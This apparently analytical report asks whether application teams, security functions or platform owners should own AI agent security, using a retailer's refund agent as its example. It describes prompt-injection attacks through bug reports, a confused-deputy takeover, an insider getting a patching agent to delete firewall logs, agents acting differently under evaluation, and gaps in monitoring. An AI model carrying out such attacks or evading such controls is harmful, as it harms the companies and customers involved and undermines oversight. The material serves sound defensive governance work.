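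Engineers describe the gap in ownership more bluntly than executives do. Splunk surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering about observability, or how well companies can see what their software is doing. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of them said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI. For 42%, the main difficulty was that another team was responsible for it. Splunk sells monitoring, so it benefits from this result, but staff and managers disagree in other surveys too. When SANS, a security training organisation, asked both groups the same question, 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal programme for managing AI risk.

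One reason may be that teams start using agents without official approval. For a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, researchers held confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) recounts that some of these organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, so an executive who is formally accountable for every agent may not know about many of them. The interviews cannot show how common this problem is, and AWS sells the systems on which companies run agents, but the incentive to skip review is easy to recognise.

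In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. If tickets arrive evenly through the day, the refund agent handles about 208 an hour and could pay out nearly 42,000 dollars in that hour.

### CISOs' fear of personal liability

Many CISOs expect to take the blame for security incidents, whoever is formally responsible. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), 78% were concerned about their own liability for such incidents. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69% had this worry in a survey by Trellix, a security software company, of 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Trellix asked in the context of insider incidents, in which the harm comes from someone or something with legitimate access. Neither figure measures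 concern about AI agents alone.

Trellix reports that CISOs at 95% of the companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year, but this figure counts any link, however minor the incident. When the CISOs divided their insider incidents by cause, they attributed an average of 43% to carelessness by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by such users, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

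Eight in ten of the 1,600 CISOs surveyed by the security company Proofpoint said their companies expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use*. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) describes a complaint that security teams became responsible for decisions they didn't make. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) says CISOs may lack the authority to prevent the incidents others blame them for. Both CISOs and the companies that sell to them have an interest in larger security budgets.

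### Whether clear ownership reduces incidents

None of these figures shows that one arrangement leads to fewer incidents than another. The nearest evidence comes from Zeltser and Yu's survey, in which respondents whose organisations had not established accountability were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. The group without established accountability was small, at roughly 40 people. Zeltser suspects that many of their organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. If so, naming an owner may be a sign of a more advanced programme rather than its cause.

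According to Kakolowski in IT Brief New Zealand, IANS found that CISOs feel more confident about the longer term when their leaders understand the stakes, when it is clear who answers for governance, and when the security team has enough people and money. But a CISO with a clear mandate and a good budget might feel confident even if the company's agents were no safer.

Incident counts alone would not show whether having a head of AI security helps, either. Large companies are more likely to have one, and they probably run more agents and attract more attackers, so they could report more incidents even if the post helped. A new owner who switches on proper logging will also find failures that nobody noticed before. A fair comparison would need companies with similar agents, a count of the tickets each agent handled, and a shared definition of an incident that made clear whether 400 late refunds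 qualified.

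## The case for the application team

If the refund agent starts paying for late returns, the application team is better placed than anyone else at the retailer to fix it. The team wrote the agent's instructions, picked its tools and requested its permissions. It works with customer service, so it knows that refunding a kettle bought 90 days ago is a mistake even when the payment system allows it. It can also reword an instruction or remove a tool the same afternoon. A central team would have to learn how the agent works and then ask the application team to make the change.

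Supporters of this view add that an agent's security failures are hard to separate from its business mistakes. A thief or an honest customer might send an email that leads the agent to issue a bad refund, and one design change, such as paying only after the warehouse scans the returned goods, would prevent the refund in either case. They conclude that the team that can make that change should be accountable for the agent's security as well as do most of the work of securing it.

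### From running a service to running an agent

The idea comes from Amazon, whose chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, explained it in 2006 in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*. Until 2001, Amazon's shop was one large program in front of shared databases. Many teams worked on the same code, and no part had a clear owner. Amazon then split the program into hundreds of services and made one team "completely responsible" for each, from deciding what it should do to operating it. Vogels called this "You build it, you run it" and said it had greatly improved quality because developers now dealt with failures and customers themselves.

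This arrangement relied on Amazon's services being isolated from each other, a condition the slogan omits. One service could get another's data only through a published interface, never by reading its database. A team could answer for its service because other teams could not interfere with its data. An agent that reads strangers' emails and acts on shared records is much less isolated.

Vogels updated the slogan to "You build it, you own it" in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels foresees rise of the 'renaissance developer'* (2025), but he was talking about code that developers write with AI, not about agents in production. *Team Topologies for the AI age* (Skelton, 2026) does apply the idea to agents. Skelton, a consultant and co-author of a well-known book on organising software teams, wants every agent to have a specific, long-lived team that governs it,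 keeps an auditable record and limits the ways an attacker could get in. Devineni, in *Your AI Agent Doesn't Have a Feature Problem*, complains that companies treat agents as product features rather than as services. A service normally has a reliability target, engineers on call, written instructions for handling failures and a named owner who carries the pager.

### What the team would have to do

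The team would first write down what the agent may do, in terms that a customer-service manager can check. For example, the agent may refund only the original card, may not refund more than the purchase price, and needs a person's approval to refund more than $20,000 in a day. The team then has to decide where to enforce each limit. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents and found that they typically put such rules in the prompt. One developer admitted that rules an agent can break are not really constraints. Others had built limits into the software by giving the agent very narrow tools, replacing free planning with a fixed workflow, or making every action reversible.

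A limit also has to cover every route to the same result. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular open-source agent projects and found that 152 had overlapping routes to similar powers, so a check on one route might not cover another. At the retailer, a cap on card refunds would not limit refunds issued as store credit.

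Few teams seem to run repeated tests with a stated failure rate. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 agent projects in depth and found that 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. Those 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. In the open-source projects, Dai and colleagues found conventional software tests in 87% but tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in only eight (5%). They also identified 45 projects in which outside text might influence a later action, so at least 37 of those had no such attack test. Companies may test their private agents more thoroughly than volunteers test open-source ones, but the difference would have to be very large for attack testing to be normal among companies.

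Tests before launch can also mislead. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* describes how a team at the ride-hailing company Lyft tested an agent on customers played by an LLM. The agent succeeded 90% of the time in these tests but did poorly with real customers. The application team would do better to test the refund agent on real tickets, with personal details removed and the right answers marked by customer-service staff.

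The team also needs a log that lets an engineer reconstruct a run. MongoDB's *Agent Observability* (2026) explains that a web service's log records requests, whereas an agent's log has to capture decisions. For each refund, the log should show which version of the model was running and the email, order record and instructions the agent had read by that point.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep setting themselves new tasks while no one is clearly responsible for switching them off. The switch should cut off the agent's access to the payment tool, not rely on a written instruction to stop. The team should test it on a quiet morning, partly to find out what happens to the tickets. If the retailer has let its support staff go, the team may hesitate to use even a working switch, because no staff would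 be left to handle the tickets.

The last duty is retesting after every change to the model or the instructions. Pan and colleagues describe agents that broke when the team moved to a newer model, so some companies kept the old model running alongside the new one. *Who Owns AI Quality?* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that tests go out of date when no team owns them, and lists handing an agent from team to team as a separate failure. Both points favour giving one team the whole job.

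Intercom, which sells a customer-support agent called Fin, lets its customers group real conversations by theme, such as refunds, and rerun the group after each change. ZURB reports that at Intercom's scale a 1% drop in quality affects thousands of conversations a day. A drop that small is hard to detect. Suppose a new instruction raises a refund agent's failure rate from 1% to 2%, adding 50 bad tickets a day. In a 300-ticket test, the expected number of failures rises from three to six, but an unchanged agent would produce six or more about 8% of the time. With 5,000 test tickets, the expected number rises from 50 to 100, which is too large an increase to plausibly be chance. The team can change the agent in an afternoon, but to confirm that quickly that the change is safe, it must already have a large test set.

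### Teams are rewarded for shipping

The application team has the most control over the agent, but it also has a launch date to meet. Of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that reducing risk increased engineering costs, 12 said it made the agent perform worse, ten said it competed with business priorities and nine mentioned time pressure. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance as their top development challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The teams they interviewed prioritized correct output over security.

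Supporters reply that "build it and run it" is meant to fix this problem, because developers who have to get up at three in the morning when the agent fails will build one that fails less often. The IBM interviews provide some support for this, as 12 developers ranked risks by how badly the agent could fail in production.

But this works only for failures that set off an alarm. Salesforce, which sells agents, observes that they tend to drift into wrong answers instead of crashing, so no alarm goes off. Wrongful refunds are even harder to notice, because the customers who receive them have no reason to complain. The usual targets do not help either. Salesforce suggests that an agent should resolve over 70% of cases without staff and pass on fewer than 15%, but an agent that approved every refund would easily meet both targets. The team would feel the consequences only if the retailer added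 wrongful refunds to the team's targets or charged them to its budget.

### Most developers are not security specialists

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes that most developers have no security experience and that security is not usually their main goal. Application teams may also include fewer trained engineers than they used to. Laycock (2026), in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, describes non-technical executives who build an application over a weekend. Even at IBM, which has an AI ethics board and its own governance software, nine of the 35 developers said agents were too new for established practices or expertise to exist, so they relied on their own judgement. These developers had already worked on the risks of their agents, so the average developer probably knows less.

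Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025 to see whether companies with strict coding standards and formal reviews avoid the weaknesses found in open-source agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the products had similar weaknesses despite those practices. The testers could read the first product's code, but they argue that a determined outsider could have learned much the same by experimenting.

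When the owner of a software project tags a bug report, the first product reads it and proposes a fix. A stranger without permission to change the project could post a report containing instructions that the owner would not see on the page. The testers used such reports to distort the proposed fixes and to run their own commands on the computer hosting the product. From there they could reach stored copies of other projects.

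The second product lets users design their own agents. A user could run any program on the host, which was poorly isolated and kept data from earlier sessions. The product's makers set few restrictions because they assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

The testers then asked the developers what protections they had. The team behind the bug-fixing assistant said a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". It also relied on a list of permitted commands, some of which could start forbidden ones, and on cloud monitoring inherited from older software. The monitoring missed the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

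Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully judge the risks. Two products cannot show how often this happens, but they do support the point about users, since both teams expected users to provide the protection. Interviews by Lee and colleagues provide better evidence on prompts, although the developers they interviewed also worked at IBM.

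The paper also reviews OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers had taken security seriously and added several layers of defence. But the permission rules had become so complicated that users could easily set them incorrectly, so more effort by developers does not always make an agent safer.

Supporters of application-team ownership can accept most of this. The team chose to give the bug-fixing assistant a tool for running commands, and could have restricted or removed it. Eykholt and colleagues recommend ready-made protections, such as an isolated environment that a developer can add with a simple call, so that developers need not become experts in prompt injection. A security adviser could help with the rest, as Microsoft's "security buddy" did. Lending the refund team a security specialist for a month is probably easier than teaching the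 security function the returns policy, but the specialist has to come back whenever the agent changes.

### No team sees the whole system

Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their job. One developer depended on a tool with a known vulnerability. The team that built the tool did not consider the vulnerability a priority, so the developer had to find a way around it. Deloitte warns of many agents without clear owners writing to the same systems.

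Suppose the retailer's marketing department has an agent that sends vouchers to unhappy customers. A customer complains about a 100-dollar kettle, receives a refund from one agent and a 100-dollar voucher from the other, and learns to do it again. Both agents stayed within their limits and passed their teams' tests.

Supporters of the build-and-run tradition reply that isolation should be restored. The order system could offer a single interface for compensation and reject any amount above the purchase price, whichever agent requests it. This would work, but neither application team owns the order system. Even people close to the tradition expect other teams to take on some of the work. According to Tessl, Patrick Debois, who coined the term "DevOps" for joining development with operations, expects platform teams to own the shared instructions and harnesses for coding agents. This objection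 weakens the view more than the other two do, because more training or better incentives would not let a team see what other teams' agents are doing.

### The three tasks at the retailer

On this view, the application team would take on all three tasks that the older division of work left without an owner. Its lead would set the tolerable failure rate before testing begins, after consulting the head of customer service. The lead would also accept the residual risk, whereas the head of customer service accepted it for the refund page. The team would write the limits on the agent's actions and ask the platform team to enforce those that belong in the environment.

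The team's on-call engineer would be responsible for stopping the agent and could do so on a Sunday without waiting for anyone to declare a security incident. The team would start repairing it on Monday. Somebody would still have to notice the problem. If the 400 late refunds came in over a month, there would be about 13 a day among 5,000 tickets, and the total paid out would barely change. An alert that counts refunds made after the return deadline would catch them within days, and people who know the returns policy are the most likely to think of setting one.

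## The case for the security function

An alert for late refunds covers only one agent. Suppose a thief persuades the refund agent to pay, gets a voucher from the marketing agent and then uses a password found in a support ticket to log in to the billing system. Three teams would each see one small oddity, but a security function that collects every agent's records has a chance of recognising the theft.

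Supporters of making the security function responsible for AI agents want it to set one security standard for all agents, monitor them all, and direct the response when one goes wrong. The security function often already has staff on duty at night and procedures for investigating attacks, whereas each application team would have to arrange its own.

### The agent as an insider

Companies have long taken precautions against harm by insiders. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that they should treat AI models the same way. Engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to a particular piece of code or training data, so a supplier's assurances are not enough. A model can cause harm without being malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Companies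 already limit the damage insiders can do by giving each person an identity, allowing them into only the systems they need and recording what they do. Nadella would place these controls outside the model, following a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass whatever enforces its permissions.

Like a clerk, the refund agent has a login, reads customer records and pays out money. The retailer does not let each department set its own rules for clerks' passwords, and it has no better reason to let each application team do so for agents. Microsoft warned in *Beware of double agents* (2025) that some workplace agents might become "double agents". The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies also warn that an attacker who takes over an agent can steal data or disable defences while the agent appears to work normally.

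The comparison has limits, and the six agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. A dishonest clerk may fear dismissal, and one clerk's bad judgement affects only that clerk's tickets, whereas a weakness in the agent affects all 5,000 tickets a day. More importantly, the clerk's manager answers for the clerk's refunds, not the security staff who issue the login. Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, but he does not say which department that person should come from, and his company, Microsoft, sells controls of this kind. The insider argument is a good reason for central control of an agent's access, but a weaker one for making the security function answer for the agent's work.

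### Attacks that cross applications

Suppose an attacker tries the same deceptive wording three times on each of the retailer's ten agents. If each team's alarm goes off at ten suspicious messages, no alarm will sound. A central team with the same threshold would see 30 messages and could block the sender everywhere.

In a harder case described by the six agencies, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", because a trusted program uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

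Whoever ran that tool probably rated it correctly when considered in isolation. It became dangerous when a powerful agent started using it, and only someone who knew how the systems were connected would have changed the rating. Many companies lack that knowledge. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, fewer than half of the security executives surveyed could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access.

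### What the six agencies advise

The NSA (2026) announced the six agencies' guidance on 30 April 2026. The agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and sorted the risks of agents into five groups.

Privilege risks come from an agent's access, and companies often grant too much of it at the design stage. A calendar bot, for example, may be able to read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. Attackers can also steal the keys an agent uses to prove its identity, especially if several agents share a key or nobody ever changes it. Design and configuration risks include unchecked components and poor separation between agents. In the support-ticket scenario, for example, the system checked permissions only at start-up and kept relying on that result.

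Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its designers did not expect or when an attacker manipulates it. In the agencies' example, an agent that installs security patches can write to almost any file on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which would make even 15,000 clean test runs less reassuring.

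Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. A small flaw can make agents pass an unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept as true, and one may pick a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. Such a failure can't be traced to a single bug, and attackers can make it more likely by publishing tools with names similar to those of real tools.

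Accountability risks are risks that no one will be able to find out afterwards what happened. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the records and a third makes the payment, investigators may be unable to tell which component or design choice caused an error. Complete logs do not always help, because they can be so long and repetitive that the useful lines are hard to find.

The agencies say little about who should be accountable. They want companies to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility clearly for errors and harm. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval. They address developers, vendors and operators but do not name the CISO or any department as the owner, so a company could follow all of this advice and still make the application team accountable.

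The agencies' advice to handle AI security within existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline, also supports the case for the security function. The agencies reason that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats, so companies can use proven methods such as access management, continuous monitoring and incident response. A new AI security department would have to rebuild much of this. But other teams can apply the same methods. The agencies also admit that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature, so security staff, like everyone else, would have to learn part of the job as they went.

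The agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether simplifying or dropping a process would be safer than giving it to an agent. Companies that go ahead should increase an agent's access and independence in stages, and reduce them after failures. The retailer could first have the agent draft replies for staff, then let it pay refunds of up to $20, and later raise the limit to $200.

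This advice is less absolute than it sounds, because the agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks are low-risk, and a team trying to meet a launch date is poorly placed to do so.

### From intake to incident command

CISOs have started to write procedures for this work. Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, reports that more than 30 of them met weekly in 2026. Their meetings led to CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Toolkit* (2026), which has templates for keeping an inventory of agents, deciding when a person must approve an action, and shutting agents down.

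At the retailer, an application team would register each planned agent before it received any credentials. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent not in it. The security function would then rate the agent's risk, perhaps on a three-level scale. The agencies suggest judging actions by their potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them.

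| Rating | Example at the retailer | Minimum controls | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Answers staff questions about the travel policy | Its own login, read-only access, a log | Application team |
| Medium | Drafts replies for support staff to send | The same, plus tests for prompt injection | Application team, with later spot checks by security staff |
| High | Issues refunds of up to 200 dollars | The same, plus payment access with a daily cap, a tested off switch and attacks by security testers | Security function |

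The security function would specify the minimum controls, and the application and internal platform teams would build them. For the refund agent, those controls could include two more measures from the guidance: credentials that work only for the current payment, and logs that the agent cannot alter.

The security function's power to block a release would have to continue after launch. ISACA, in *Five Signs Your Organization Is Underestimating AI Risk at Senior Levels*, warns that risk ownership becomes unclear once AI goes live, so the security function would attach conditions to its approval. The agent would need another review if it were given a new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit, but not for a minor change such as a reworded greeting.

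After launch, security staff would compare the agent's actions with a baseline of normal behaviour. The application team would have to supply that baseline, since a security analyst is unlikely to know how many refunds are normal in the week after Christmas. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected.

During an incident, one member of the security function would take command, direct the other teams and decide whether to stop the agent. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, advises investigators to treat agents as actors in their own right, not as extensions of a user. Investigators need a record of the permissions the agent used and the limits it crossed, as well as the instructions and context that the application team should already be logging.

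### Setting the standard or owning the risk

A security function could do all this work as either a checker or an owner. As a checker, it writes the standard, tests agents against it and reports the results, while a business manager accepts the remaining risk. As an owner, it also accepts that risk, so the CISO answers for the loss when the refund agent pays a thief.

In Australian government practice, the security function is closer to a checker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cyber security roles* (2026) give the CISO the task of anticipating changes in threats and technology and leading improvements. The same agency's *Using the Information security manual* (2026) distinguishes the system owner, the assessor who tests whether the controls work, and the authorising officer who approves the choice of controls. The six agencies' guidance fits this division, since it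 tells companies to use only components that the system's owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts. A CISO could hardly do that for every agent in a large company.

A veto makes the two roles harder to separate. A security function that can block the refund agent is making part of a business decision, and if it approves the agent, other executives may say it shares the blame. The retailer could let a senior executive overrule the veto in writing. This would record who accepted the risk and keep an overcautious CISO from holding up a useful product indefinitely.

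### Blame without control

Even with a veto, a CISO may be blamed for other people's decisions. Erwin, the CISO of the cloud company Fastly, objects in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (2026) that companies hold one executive accountable while the necessary people, budgets and systems belong to other teams. In Fastly's survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach, although IT operations helped manage incidents slightly more often than cybersecurity teams did. At the retailer, customer service would set the targets and the application team would pick the tools, but the CISO would have to explain the loss to the board.

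The usual reply is that the duty must come with matching powers. Constellation Research, in *The Unsung Heroes of the AI Paradigm Shift*, calls for CISOs to have a defined right to pause AI. It also wants security budgets adjusted when, for example, an agent gains more access or a control stops working. If the retailer raised the refund limit from 200 to 500 dollars, the security team would get money for new attack tests, and the CISO could block the increase until the tests were done. Ryan Whelan of Accenture, whom Alspach (2026) interviewed for *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, wants a fully empowered executive who examines AI risk daily and reports regularly to the board. Erwin adds that boards should ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to fix a known risk, and who accepted that risk if the company postponed the fix.

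These powers would make it fair to hold a CISO accountable for stolen credentials or excessive access, but not for the 400 late refunds. To prevent those, the CISO would have to control the returns policy, the agent's instructions and the customer-service targets, and would in effect be running customer service. Deloitte concludes that no single function can manage every AI risk from end to end, but it also warns against leaving accountability unclear.

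### Reviews that become a queue

Central review also takes time. In *Cybersecurity at AI Speed Requires Synchronization*, BCG observes that a task that is urgent for one team loses priority when it passes to another, which delays launches and can lead to breaches. Agents add to the work because they need another review after each significant change.

The delay can grow quickly. In a simple queueing model, where requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average turnaround in weeks is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of reviews staff can finish per week and λ is the number of requests per week. If staff can finish 20 reviews and teams submit 16 requests, the average turnaround is a quarter of a week. Three more requests, an increase of less than a fifth, raise it to a full week. With 20 or more requests, the queue keeps growing.

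If the process is strict, some teams will launch agents without asking, as executives told AWS's researchers. The security function would know least about the agents that had avoided its checks, so a strict process could leave the retailer less safe than a more lenient one.

Risk ratings are the best remedy, because they let teams approve simple agents and changes themselves. If half of the 19 weekly requests no longer needed central review, the average turnaround for the rest would fall to about half a working day. CyberRisk Alliance advises giving business teams a clear way to experiment safely, and BCG recommends central authority with decentralised execution. Refusing credentials to unregistered agents would also discourage evasion, although it would not stop an employee from running an agent under their own login.

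### Checking one's own work

Suppose the security function runs the filter that screens customers' emails for prompt injection. If the filter misses attacks, the security function reports a failure it caused, and the CISO has a reason to play it down.

Security staff make mistakes too. In ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*, Vintz describes an agent that let thousands of employees retrieve information they were not supposed to see. The company's own security team had set it up incorrectly, giving it access to financial models, strategic documents and internal messages. Tenable sells security software, and one anecdote cannot show how common such errors are, but a team is unlikely to report a mistake it does not know it has made.

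Under the three lines model, internal audit could check the controls that the security function runs, and the six agencies recommend regular reviews by outsiders. Both kinds of review would probably happen too rarely to catch a filter that stopped working the night before. The retailer could instead have the platform team run the filter and the security function test it. This is better, but it makes the security function a checker and gives up much of the case for making it the owner.

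### The failure rate, the limits and the off switch

If the security function owned the refund agent's risk, the CISO would consult customer service and, before the agent was tested, decide how many wrong refunds a day the retailer could tolerate. The CISO would also accept the residual risk. If the security function only checked the agent, it would set a maximum failure rate for all high-risk agents, and the head of customer service would accept the risk below that maximum.

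Security staff would also write the limits on daily payouts, recipients and the records the agent may combine. The application team would warn them about limits that would make the agent useless. Security staff could require the shared limit on refunds and vouchers that neither application team could impose on the other.

The security function is the natural choice to be in charge of shutting the agent down, because it may be the only one of these teams with someone at work on a Sunday night. Its analyst on duty could immediately cut off the agent's access to the payment tool. The application team would repair the agent, and the security function would approve the restart. But 13 late refunds a day would not set off a security alarm, so someone who knew the returns policy would first have to tell the analyst that the payments were wrong.

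## The case for the platform owner

Supporters of making the platform owner responsible for agent security argue that the owner controls the only limits an agent cannot override with the text it generates. The shared platform issues the refund agent's credentials, passes its requests to other software and keeps the log. It also provides the switch that the security analyst uses to stop the agent on a Sunday.

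The case for making the platform owner responsible starts from the fact that testing cannot guarantee what a model will decide. A payment limit is conventional software, so the older security routine still works for the limits even though it no longer works for the agent. It also makes sense to build the limits once, because if ten application teams each wrote their own payment check, thieves would target the weakest one.

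### Limiting the damage

Anthropic gave a detailed version of this argument in its March 2026 letter to NIST, which divides an agent into model, tools, harness and environment. Controls in these four layers catch different failures, so more of one kind does not make up for the lack of another. Hard limits in the environment apply to whatever gets through the other layers. Anthropic concludes that a company should spend less effort asking whether the model can be compromised and more asking "what is the scope of damage if it is?" Tight limits also allow a company to let an agent work more freely inside them and ask people for approval less often.

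Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) makes the same argument for general readers, with the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel bill above the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it asks the user whether to look up the expense policy. The model was right to ask, but the limit would have held even if the model had decided badly.

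The article also shows that some controls outside the model are instructions rather than hard limits, such as a harness telling the model to flag any expense above $100. The platform owner's case depends on the parts of the harness and environment that enforce limits in code.

The argument suits Anthropic as a model supplier. In its letter, the company also opposes mandatory technical designs, and the April article urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. But Anthropic sells complete agent products as well as models, so the argument also implies work for its own engineers.

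A more serious weakness is that the argument covers how large a loss can get but barely covers how often losses occur. At an error rate of 1%, the refund agent could still pay out $10,000 a day by mistake. A cap of $20,000 a day on all refunds would stop a thief with full control of the agent from taking a million dollars. But if genuine refunds were below $10,000 a day, the cap would not stop the $10,000 of mistaken ones, which only a better agent would reduce.

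### One refund on a governed platform

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a 100-dollar kettle, order 4417. The platform's work began before launch, when the application team registered the agent by submitting its purpose, its tools, the data it may read, and the names of a business owner and a technical owner. The platform turned this into a registry entry that other systems can query. *Beyond Human Identity*, a Cloud Security Alliance article (Mukhija and Gupta, 2026), proposes also recording a trust level and whether the agent is still in service. An entry can go out of date, for example when an owner leaves the company or the team adds a tool without telling anyone.

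The platform then uses the registry entry, and evidence that the program asking is really the refund agent, to give the agent a cryptographic identity that no other program or person uses. Many companies skip this step. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments, describes how people commonly give agents their own usernames and passwords. A service then can't tell the agent from the person. A separate identity lets the service distinguish them, but an attacker who takes over the computer running the agent can still use that identity from there.

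When the ticket arrives, the agent presents its identity to a credential service and receives a token, which is a digital pass. This one might allow the agent to read order 4417 and refund up to 100 dollars on it within the next five minutes. The common alternative is a fixed key that works for months on every order. NIST warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief could still steal the token and use it before it expires. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession reduces this risk by requiring the sender to prove that it also holds a matching cryptographic key. The order number must come from the ticket system, because if the model supplied it, a manipulated agent could request a token for someone else's order.

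The model now proposes a refund of 100 dollars to the original card. The proposal, the token and the agent's registry entry go to a policy gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. The gateway allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The gateway can fail if a rule is missing or if the agent can reach the payment system by another route.

The gateway also checks the amount. If the kettle cost p dollars, the retailer has already paid r dollars in compensation on the order, the daily cap is D and the agent has paid out d so far today, then the refund a must satisfy

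a ≤ min(200, p − r, D − d)

All these figures have to come from the retailer's own records. If the gateway took the purchase price from the model, someone could change that price with a persuasive email. The gateway also has to reserve the money before it approves the payment. Otherwise, if two requests for the same kettle arrive together, it may read r as zero for both and approve both.

Next, the platform records the decision. The log entry should name the agent, its owner, the ticket, the version of the rules and the verdict. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want such records to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did, so that a company can assign responsibility after a failure. Even software designed for logging can leave gaps; Tripathi and colleagues report audit completeness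 of 98.6% for their policy-checking software. At that rate, about 70 of the retailer's tickets a day would lack a full record.

If the agent starts to behave oddly, the platform can suspend it in stages. Mukhija and Gupta suggest narrowing its permissions, demanding further verification, pausing it until a person approves, or revoking its access. But if the payment system checks only whether a token has expired, tokens issued in the last five minutes will still work after the agent loses its access. At 208 tickets an hour, the agent could issue about 17 refunds in five minutes, worth at most 3,400 dollars. Checking the registry on every payment would prevent this but make payments depend on one more system.

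The platform owner also has to decide what should trigger a suspension. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers a useful definition of a control incident: significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The 400 late refunds would arguably qualify. The document's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document also advises verifying and strengthening an agent's containment before restarting it.

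### When one agent asks another

The refund agent may need to ask a delivery agent whether the kettle has come back. The delivery agent can track any parcel and rebook deliveries. If the refund agent gave it its own token, the delivery agent could issue refunds. If the delivery agent used all its own permissions, a manipulated refund agent could have it look up a stranger's parcel.

The safer rule is that each agent in the chain gets only the authority that both the request and its own role allow:

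authority passed on = authority of the caller ∩ authority of the agent called

If the refund agent may read the order, track its parcel and pay 100 dollars, and the delivery agent may track all parcels and rebook deliveries, the intersection of their permissions is tracking that one parcel. OAuth token exchange, a technical standard from 2020, provides a way to issue a token limited to that permission. The refund agent sends its token to the identity service and receives a new one that names both the party the request is for and the agent now acting, so the parcel system can trace the chain of delegation. Mukhija and Gupta warn that when an agent passes on all its authority, attackers can gain privileges through every agent below it.

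Other restrictions have to be passed on with the request too. In the scheme by Tripathi and colleagues, the second agent inherits any requirement for human approval, and its budget can't be larger than the first agent's. Otherwise, an agent that needed permission for a payment could avoid asking by getting a less restricted agent to make it.

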